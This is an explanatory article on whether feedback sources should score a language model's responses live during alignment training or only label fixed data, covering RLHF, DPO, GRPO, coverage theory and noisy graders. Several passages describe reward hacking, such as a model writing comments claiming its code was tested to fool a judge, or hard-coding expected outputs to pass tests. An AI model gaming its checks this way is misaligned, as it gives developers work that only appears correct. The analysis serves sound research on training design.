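# When to query a feedback source during alignment training and when to use it only to label fixed data

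## How feedback reaches a model in training

After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet reliably behave as its developer intends. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training or alignment training. Much of the training signal in this stage consists of judgments, for example that one response is better than another, that a program works, or that an answer is misleading. These judgments come from people, other language models and automatic checkers, all of which make mistakes. Developers must also choose whether a feedback source will score the model's new responses throughout training or label a fixed set of responses once, before training starts.

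A developer who wants to improve a model that writes code might have three sources of feedback. Unit tests, which run the model's program and compare its output with the expected result, take seconds and cost almost nothing, but they check only the behaviour somebody wrote a test for. An AI judge, a second language model with instructions for grading, can assess any response for clarity or security, but each assessment requires another model call. Expert raters would notice the most, but the budget pays for perhaps 3,000 of their judgments, which is very few if every new response needs a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, reports 64 sampled responses per question and a batch size of 1,024. At about a thousand scores per batch, the expert judgments would run out after about three batches.

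Based on cost alone, the tests should score responses during training and the experts should not. However, the model may learn to exploit a cheap scorer's mistakes, and the experts' 3,000 labels can train another model to score every response in their place. Comparing these options requires some detail about how training uses judgments.

### Policies, preferences and the objective

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, where the state is the text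 so far and the action is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

The reference policy matters because training on a reward can damage a model that was already good at many things. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, calls the result over-optimization: the model learns too much from one reward, and its performance elsewhere drops. Many methods therefore penalize the KL divergence between the two policies,

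$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses that the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If each of these responses is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

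Feedback often takes the form of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Developers collect data in this form in large part because raters find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The label is relative, though. Lambert points out in the same textbook's chapter on preference data that the chosen response need not be correct, and that sometimes both responses are wrong.

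The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that every response has some underlying reward $r^*(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

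Nobody observes $r^*$ directly. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer estimates it with a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline in three phases. The developer fine-tunes the model on good example responses, samples pairs of answers from it for people to compare, and fits the reward model by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

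$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

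This objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The exponential amplifies small differences in score. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores 0.2 higher than another, the odds of producing it rather than the other are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The factor is the same whether the extra 0.2 reflects real quality or a flaw in the reward model.

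### What one update does

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula above so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that training can apply directly to the policy. Let $q_w$ be the probability that the policy gives the chosen response, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it, and let $q_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss for one preference pair is then

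$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset of pairs. The symbols $\sigma$ and $\beta$ keep their meanings. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an implicit reward, which is positive if the policy now gives the response more probability than the reference policy does. One update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of pairs from the dataset.
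2. Compute the probability of each chosen and each rejected response under the policy and under the reference policy, and from these the implicit rewards.
3. Give each pair a weight, $\sigma$(implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one). At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every weight is 0.5. Once the chosen response leads by 2, the weight has fallen to about 0.12.
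4. Change the parameters so as to raise the probability of the chosen responses and lower that of the rejected ones, in proportion to the weights.

These steps neither sample from the policy nor query a feedback source. The pairs could be any age, and a different model could have written them.

In policy-gradient methods, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a feedback source scores them, and training converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response was than expected. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the update moves the parameters in the direction $A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $A$ is the advantage and the gradient is the direction that makes the response more likely. The response therefore becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. After one or a few steps, the policy generates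 a new batch of responses.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind much early RLHF, estimates the expected reward with a value function, another model that predicts the final reward from each point in the response. PPO also limits how much each update changes the policy. It uses the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once an update has pushed this ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ or below $1-\varepsilon$ in the intended direction, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, the token stops contributing to the update.

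Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value function and compares responses with one another. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $S$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token in the response receives this same advantage. The rest of the update resembles PPO, including the limit on the ratio.

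In the coding case, suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task, and each program scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. If two pass, each passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about 2.6. If all pass or all fail, the policy learns nothing from the task. The formula therefore reinforces a passing program most strongly when passes are rare, even if the tests passed it by mistake. Lambert describes a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so favours prompts on which nearly all the responses get the same result. The drawback is that the variant gives less weight to hard prompts that the policy solves only once in many attempts.

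The original GRPO includes a KL penalty, whose coefficient $\beta$ is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Developers often omit the penalty when the scorer is an automatic check of correctness. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, notes that many implementations set $\beta$ to zero. The limit on the ratio still applies, but it only restricts how far the policy moves from the version that generated the latest batch, so over thousands of batches the policy can move far from its starting point.

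### Who judges, and what the policy is optimized against

Calling DPO "offline" and PPO or GRPO "online" is not precise enough, because the words do not have one settled meaning. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls learning online if the current policy generates the responses and a preference function labels them as they are generated. The function can be a person, a reward model or another language model. Zhao and colleagues instead sort methods by whether the responses come from the current policy (on-policy) or from elsewhere (off-policy), a distinction they treat as related to online/offline but not identical. Lambert reports a looser usage for preference data, in which "on-policy" means only that the responses come from the current family of models.

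The reinforcement learning step of classic RLHF is online under the definition that Guo and colleagues use, even though no person needs to see a response after that step begins. People have already labeled responses from an earlier model, and a reward model trained on those labels scores the new responses.

Training runs differ in two separate ways, which are whether the original feedback source judges new responses as the policy changes and whether the policy is optimized against a score of its own responses. Classic RLHF does only the second. Combining these two distinctions gives four common arrangements.

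| Arrangement | Does the source judge new responses? | Is the policy optimized against judgments of its own responses? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | No | No; the responses stay the same throughout | DPO on an existing preference dataset |
| Labels refreshed in rounds | Yes, between rounds | Partly; the responses come from the policy at the start of the round | Iterative DPO |
| Live proxy | No | Yes, using a model trained on the source's labels | Classic RLHF; standard RLAIF |
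| Live source | Yes, throughout | Yes, using the source itself | Training on verifiable rewards; direct RLAIF |

RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts that in the original version, a language model supplied the preference labels for harmlessness, people still supplied those for helpfulness, and the rest of the pipeline was the same as in RLHF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms. In the standard form, the AI judge labels pairs of responses in advance, and a reward model learns from the labels and then scores new responses in the judge's place during training. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating becomes the reward, with no reward model in between. The same model can be the judge in both forms, but only the judge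 in direct RLAIF sees how the policy's responses change during training.

The difference between feedback in rounds and continuous feedback is a matter of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it with $s$, the number of training updates between each copying of the trained model's weights to the model that generates responses. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when $s = \infty$. Iterative DPO is usually close to offline because it goes through the entire dataset before generating new responses.

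An algorithm's name also doesn't determine how feedback reaches the model. Lanchantin and colleagues run GRPO with a live source, an answer checker, on mathematics problems and with a live proxy, a reward model, on open-ended requests. DPO can have a live source too, as when Guo and colleagues apply its loss to fresh pairs that an AI judge labels at every step. In the version of iterative DPO that they list for comparison, a reward model labels the new responses, which refreshes the data without going back to the people who gave the original labels.

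The developer with 3,000 expert judgments could therefore use them to label pairs for a single run of DPO, use them to train a reward model that scores every program, or save half of them for responses the model has not yet generated.

### Kinds of source and what reliability means

Many preference labels still come from people. People can judge qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, but their labels arrive slowly. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Human labels also reflect biases that a model can learn, such as a preference for long answers, certain formatting or agreement with the user's stated beliefs.

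An AI judge answers within seconds and follows written instructions, so a developer can change the standard by changing the prompt. But the order in which two responses appear can affect which one it picks, so Lee and colleagues show it each pair in both orders and average the results.

A verifier checks correctness by matching an answer against a reference, running a test suite or checking a formal proof. Exact matching can reject correct answers, so Lanchantin and colleagues use a tool that recognizes 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. They also remove problems whose reference answers may be wrong, and multiple-choice problems, because a policy can guess the right option without any useful reasoning. A verifier can run live during training, or it can sort stored responses into correct and incorrect ones, which then form preference pairs for DPO.

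Detectors check for one property, such as deception, and return a flag or a probability. A reward model reproduces the judgments of whoever labelled its training data, with added errors, so it does not belong in this list of sources.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to decide which source should score responses live during training. It combines the share of good responses that a source accepts (its true-positive rate) with the share of bad ones that it accepts (its false-positive rate), and it does not show the pattern of the errors. Two judges may each wrongly accept 5% of bad programs, one more or less at random and the other whenever a comment in the code claims that the program has been tested. If the second judge scores live, the model may write such a comment, and training can then reinforce it because the judge repeats the mistake whenever the comment appears.

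The last part is stability as the policy changes. Developers usually measure error rates on responses from the model before training. With fixed labels, the worry is coverage, meaning how well the stored responses represent those the trained policy will give. With a live source, the worry is that training changes the mix of responses being scored. Suppose a developer's test suite accepts every program that hard-codes the expected outputs but no other bad programs, and that these make up 2% of the starting model's bad programs. The false-positive rate is then 2%. If training raises their share to half of all bad programs, the rate rises to 50%, even though the tests are the same.

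## What training on fixed data loses as the model changes

A correct label on a stored response can become less useful as training changes which responses the model gives, even though the label stays correct. Suppose the preferred programs in a developer's 3,000 labelled pairs tend to check their inputs for errors. Training on these pairs makes such checks more common, and the model may soon write programs with more checks than any program in the dataset, some of them pointless. None of the labels apply to these programs. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the model now gives.

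Distribution shift occurs in both online and offline training, but in online training the new programs are scored. If the extra checks make programs worse and the scorer gives those programs lower scores, the next updates make the checks less common. Offline training continues to use the original 3,000 pairs.

### How unlabelled responses gain probability

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the probabilities of its two responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains a comparison between two of them. The table gives their probabilities under the reference policy and under two policies that training might produce.

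| Response | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Rejected | 30% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Unlabelled | 40% | 39.4% | 89.9% |

Policy A doubles the probability of the chosen response, while policy B cuts it to a third of its reference value and gives the unlabelled response nine times out of ten. The ratio $q_w/q_l$ is still 100 for both, so the DPO loss is the same. The classic RLHF objective does distinguish them, because policy B has a higher KL divergence from the reference policy (0.61 against 0.39) and the reward model would score the unlabelled response whenever policy B produced it.

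*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves a general version of this. Every policy that solves the PPO objective also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss favour responses absent from the data and do not solve the PPO objective. PPO's protection against favouring such responses depends on the reward model, which may score an unlabelled response too highly if it was trained on narrow data.

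The three-response example shows only what the loss allows. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) measured what happens in training by tracking the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. Under DPO, this probability gradually fell, so the probability of other responses must have risen. Earlier work had attributed the fall to fixed data. *Rethinking DPO* also attributes it to the loss, because a modified loss kept the combined probability high and stable.

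*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an update raises a response's probability when the response's true win rate in its comparisons is higher than the current policy's implicit rewards predict. The probability of a response that appears in no pair changes only as a side effect of updates on other responses.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports an experiment in which DPO training meant to teach the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful responses. The paper traces this to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, which makes it hard to lower the probability of one without also lowering the other's. Filtering out these pairs mitigated the problem, so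 a developer can sometimes repair a fixed dataset without collecting new labels.

### The same labels, with and without live scoring

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public preference datasets: one on summarization, two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which predicts which of two responses is better, and used it to relabel the pairs. This model stood in for human raters and, unlike them, could also evaluate every trained policy.

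The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first used the same pairs to train a preference model of the same size as the policy. The preference model then labelled fresh pairs of responses from the policy throughout training. It was a smaller, live proxy for the golden model, which did not judge any of the new responses during training.

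Both arms used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO's:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected response's by a wider margin. The IPO loss is lowest when that margin is one half, so it penalizes widening the margin further.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. With both methods, the win rate against a fixed baseline first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, with larger gaps on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with various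 learning rates, penalties and training lengths but used a single configuration for online training.

In most reinforcement learning, an online advantage would be expected because the environment returns a true reward for each new action. Here, the online arm's only information about the raters' preferences came from labels that the offline arm also had. Its preference model summarized those labels imperfectly, and its predictions for new responses were extrapolated from them. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, such processing can lose information about the raters' preferences but cannot add any.

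Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement overall, except on Chatbot Arena, where the result came close to online training |
| The stored responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy, with golden labels | Win rates rose slightly and then stayed low |
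| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Preference models were more accurate than policies, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| Losses that compare two responses are at fault | Train only on the winning response of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

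The shuffling test is the most informative because it keeps every response and label and changes only when the policy trains on each pair. Replaying the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the starting policy and the data are the same. Under the IPO loss, shuffling the pairs removed most of the online advantage. A little shuffling did no harm, so a pair seems to remain useful for a while after the policy that generated it has changed.

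This finding depends on the loss and the size of the policy. When the loss only raised the probability of the winning response, offline training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training. With larger policies, training on the shuffled pairs also closed much of the gap on two of the three datasets tested. In these cases, access to the right responses mattered more than their order. But a developer could not have collected those responses in advance, because they came from a series of policies that the online run produced.

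When used as classifiers, offline policies learned to pick the winner in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs. Online policies stayed at around 50% or below, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better responses. The winning responses in the dataset lost probability in every kind of run, most of all in offline runs. Offline policies often met their objective by lowering the probability of the winners and lowering that of the losers even more, as policy B does in the table above. They still improved on the starting policy, but indirectly.

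The models were small by current standards, and the "true" preferences came from another neural network. Such a network may be easier for a preference model to imitate than a crowd of people, which would make the online arm look better than it should. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled setting may have affected how hard the rewards were to model.

### Learning to judge before learning to write

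*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same result as DPO if ordinary reward models can express exactly the same scoring rules as DPO's implicit reward, which is itself a reward model, the policy can represent the best solution, and training always finds the optimum. This holds for any number of labels, whichever responses they cover.

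In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to summarize posts, using the same loss (DPO's), starting model and preference data in both arms. For each round of online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and used the top and bottom ones as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates:

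| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one pass through the data | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| One online round from the starting policy | 56.1% |
| One online round after offline DPO | 59.3% |

Their explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognize than to write. A fairly simple rule might capture what makes a summary good, but a policy that follows the rule has to get a long series of word choices right. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a few thousand labels may be enough to learn the rule but too few to learn the policy directly. Online training first finds a simple reward model and then a policy that is optimal for it. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but are not optimal for any simple rule. On this account, online training's advantage comes from a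 bias towards simple rules, which suits the task, and requires no new information about what people prefer.

Several results support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out its best summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size. Online training also gave little or no benefit on two tasks chosen to make judging about as hard as writing. On the first, writing two-word summaries, an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference to score this way, and a writer who knew it could copy it. The online round moved this score from 0.354 to 0.352. But on ordinary summaries, the gap between online and offline training stayed at 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, although their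 theory implies that it should vanish with enough labels.

The account only partly fits Tang and colleagues' results. It explains why their preference models judged fresh responses more accurately than their policies did. It explains less well why, under the IPO loss, offline training on the shuffled pairs mostly did worse than online training. Those pairs already carried the preference model's labels, so the timing of the data must have mattered as well as the quality of the judge.

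Tang and colleagues' online policy generated new pairs for every update, while Swamy and colleagues sampled once per round and then trained on a fixed set. The jump from 49.7% to 56.1% therefore cannot come from updating the feedback as the policy changes. Some of it may come from the source of the responses, because the original preference data contained summaries from many different policies. When Swamy and colleagues built a new dataset from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred ones, offline DPO reached 56.8% and an online round from the same starting policy reached 58.8%. An online round from the offline-trained policy reached 65.2%. That larger gain combines fresh responses with the reward model's judgments, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

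Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that DPO struggles because it must learn to write responses in order to judge them. They trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. DPO's implicit reward model reached 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly above the 98.0% of an ordinary reward model, yet the same model generated no correct routes. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on the specific words in a response. Implicit reward models tended to do worse than ordinary ones when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but about as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Both groups agree that an ordinary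 reward model often learns more from the same labels, but they disagree about why.

If that is so, some of the benefit should be available without fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this by training a separate preference model on a fixed dataset and using it to soften the dataset's labels. A softened label might give a response a 70% chance of winning, where the original label recorded only that it won. A policy trained on the old responses with these labels performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train. Zhang and colleagues still think fresh responses are part of why iterative training works, but their result shows that a preference model can help a policy that never trains on its own responses.

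### Coverage and the number of labels

Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues compared offline training with online training in which a model trained on the original labels, rather than the source of those labels, judged the fresh responses. If the source labels fresh responses, the information argument no longer applies, because each batch adds information that the first dataset lacked. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much this can save.

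Their analysis describes each response by a list of numerical features and measures how well a sampling policy $\pi$ covers the target policy $\pi^*$, the one that training should ideally reach. Let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be the covariance of the features among responses from $\pi$, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Coverage is then

$$C_{\pi \to \pi^*} = \inf\{C > 0 : \mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot \mathbb{V}(\pi)\}.$$

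It is the smallest number $C$ such that no feature or weighted sum of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the target policy as under the sampling policy. A high value means poor coverage.

Suppose the only feature is whether a program checks for a rare error. The target policy includes the check in half of its programs, so the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The starting policy includes it in 0.5% of programs, so the variance is about 0.005 and $C$ is about 50. Nearly all pairs from the starting policy compare two programs without the check, and their labels can't be used to estimate its value. Once training has raised the share to 10%, the variance is 0.09 and $C$ is below 3. A fresh batch of the same size from the updated policy contains many more useful comparisons.

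Kim and colleagues prove that this improvement can sustain itself. If each batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the target, which improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable distance between the learned parameters and the target's, and let $R$ limit how far the target can be from the starting policy. $C$ now stands for the worst coverage among policies within a distance $R$ of the target. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the number of labelled pairs required is

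$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The number of labels needed for training on fixed data grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$, while one term in the on-policy requirement grows only as $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to 10,000 and about 230. The on-policy requirement also has a term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, which can be larger. In this setting $C$ cannot exceed $e^{2R}$, so $C = 100$ requires $R$ to be at least 2.3. At that minimum, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ is about 530, and on-policy training would need about 19 times fewer labels than training on fixed data. Demanding more precision would not widen that ratio, since both requirements would then grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

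The numbers illustrate how the requirements scale, but they can't be used to set a labelling budget, because the constants can be large and the offline figure is a worst case in which the starting policy covers the target badly. The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that a policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on known features, and that training can reach the target policy.

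Most importantly, it assumes an exact preference oracle, meaning that individual labels may be noisy but each response wins exactly as often as its true reward implies. A judge that favours programs with reassuring comments breaks this assumption, however many labels it supplies. As Kim and colleagues note, training would then converge to the judge's preferences. Better coverage would only make the policy learn the judge's mistakes faster.

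On-policy training and training on fixed data both need roughly $C$ labels before the policy can learn much, because the first responses come from the starting policy either way. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that online preference training in general can rank what the policy produces but has difficulty producing good behaviour that the policy rarely shows. If the starting model almost never writes the error check, live feedback will have few examples of it to reinforce.

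The experiments that accompany the theory show an on-policy advantage but do not test the label counts. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, using a reward model to label the data in both arms. Three passes over fixed data raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat responses, from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds with fresh responses raised it to 45.4%. On a summarization task, a policy trained repeatedly on the first round's data stopped improving early and then got slightly worse, while the on-policy version did much better. In both cases, however, the on-policy arm used several times as many labels because it received newly labelled pairs in every round.

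### When fixed data is enough

Choosing the fixed responses carefully can remove much of the problem. In a design by Kim and colleagues, half of the responses in each batch come from the current policy and half from a distribution that the developer computes before training. The fixed half spreads responses across the features, so that important differences are sampled even if the starting policy rarely produces them. Under similar assumptions, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on $C$.

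This is still partly online, since the second round needs labeled responses from the updated policy. The developer must also know the relevant features and compute the best spread of responses for every prompt. That is feasible in a small mathematical model, but much harder when the responses are whole programs and nobody has a complete list of what makes them good.

An approach that needs fewer resources is to sample the dataset from a policy close to the starting one. Tang and colleagues compared offline training on pairs from several stages of an online run, all with golden labels. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked best. Pairs from later stages worked worse, even though their responses were better, and a bigger contrast between the two responses did not help by itself. The original datasets were hard to improve on, probably because the starting policy had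 trained on their responses and already produced similar ones.

A developer who can pay for 3,000 expert judgments but can't collect more during training should be wary of using them on excellent programs from a stronger model. The experts should probably judge programs that the developer's own model writes now. Those labels are most informative while the model is still close to its starting policy, so the developer also has a reason to keep the KL penalty strong or stop training early.

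## Which feedback errors training amplifies

A grader that scores the model's new programs covers ones that a fixed dataset misses, but its mistakes enter every update. Some mistakes do little more than slow learning, even when very common, while others start out rare and end up affecting most of the model's responses. Which happens depends mainly on whether the model can cause the mistake by writing in a particular way.

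### Random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and on nothing else about the prompt or the response. Suppose a grader with random errors accepts correct responses with probability $t$ and incorrect ones with probability $f$, so that $J = t - f$. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, write the expected reward as

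$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = f + Jc.$$

If the policy is correct a fraction $a$ of the time, the average reward is $f + Ja$. Subtracting the average, as GRPO does, leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J(c - a).$$

A perfect grader would give a signal of $c - a$, so random errors multiply the signal by $J$. The false-positive rate $f$ cancels because it adds the same amount to every response's expected reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the signal's size but not its direction.

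Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that $J = 0.6$, and the policy is right 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader accepts 180 right ones and 240 wrong ones, so about 57% of the rewards go to wrong answers. Training still favors right answers, because the 240 rewards are spread over 800 wrong answers, an average of 0.3 each, while right answers receive 0.9 on average. The mean reward over all answers is 0.42, so the average advantage is 0.48 for right answers and −0.12 for wrong ones, which is 0.6 times the 0.8 and −0.2 that a perfect grader would give. After dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the gap between right and wrong answers is about 1.2, compared with 2.5 for a perfect grader.

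Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to a whole training run. In their simplest model, with one right and one wrong answer to a prompt, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If $J$ is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If $J$ is zero, it drifts without direction, and if $J$ is negative, it falls towards zero. A positive $J$ below 1 affects only the speed. At $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps to get to the same place.

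To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and corrupted the test results at random. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the Qwen model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
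| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they do not show that noisy training eventually catches up with noise-free training. With a KL penalty, the theory does not predict that it will, because the pull towards the reference policy balances the reward at an accuracy that depends on $J$. A noisier grader therefore leaves the policy permanently worse.

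At $J = 0.3$, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives a rare pass a large advantage. At the start of training, the grader that rejects 70% of correct programs accepts only about 4% of all programs, while the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts about 74%, so the stricter grader gives a stronger signal. Its lead may not last, because in the theory the policy's error rate eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects a correct program, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does, where $t$ is now training time.

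The best-known evidence that models tolerate noise is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics dataset, so $J = 0.2$. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without noise. At 50%, where $J = 0$, the model learned nothing. But Gupta and Joshi point out that another model in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30%, where $J = 0.4$ predicts only slower learning.

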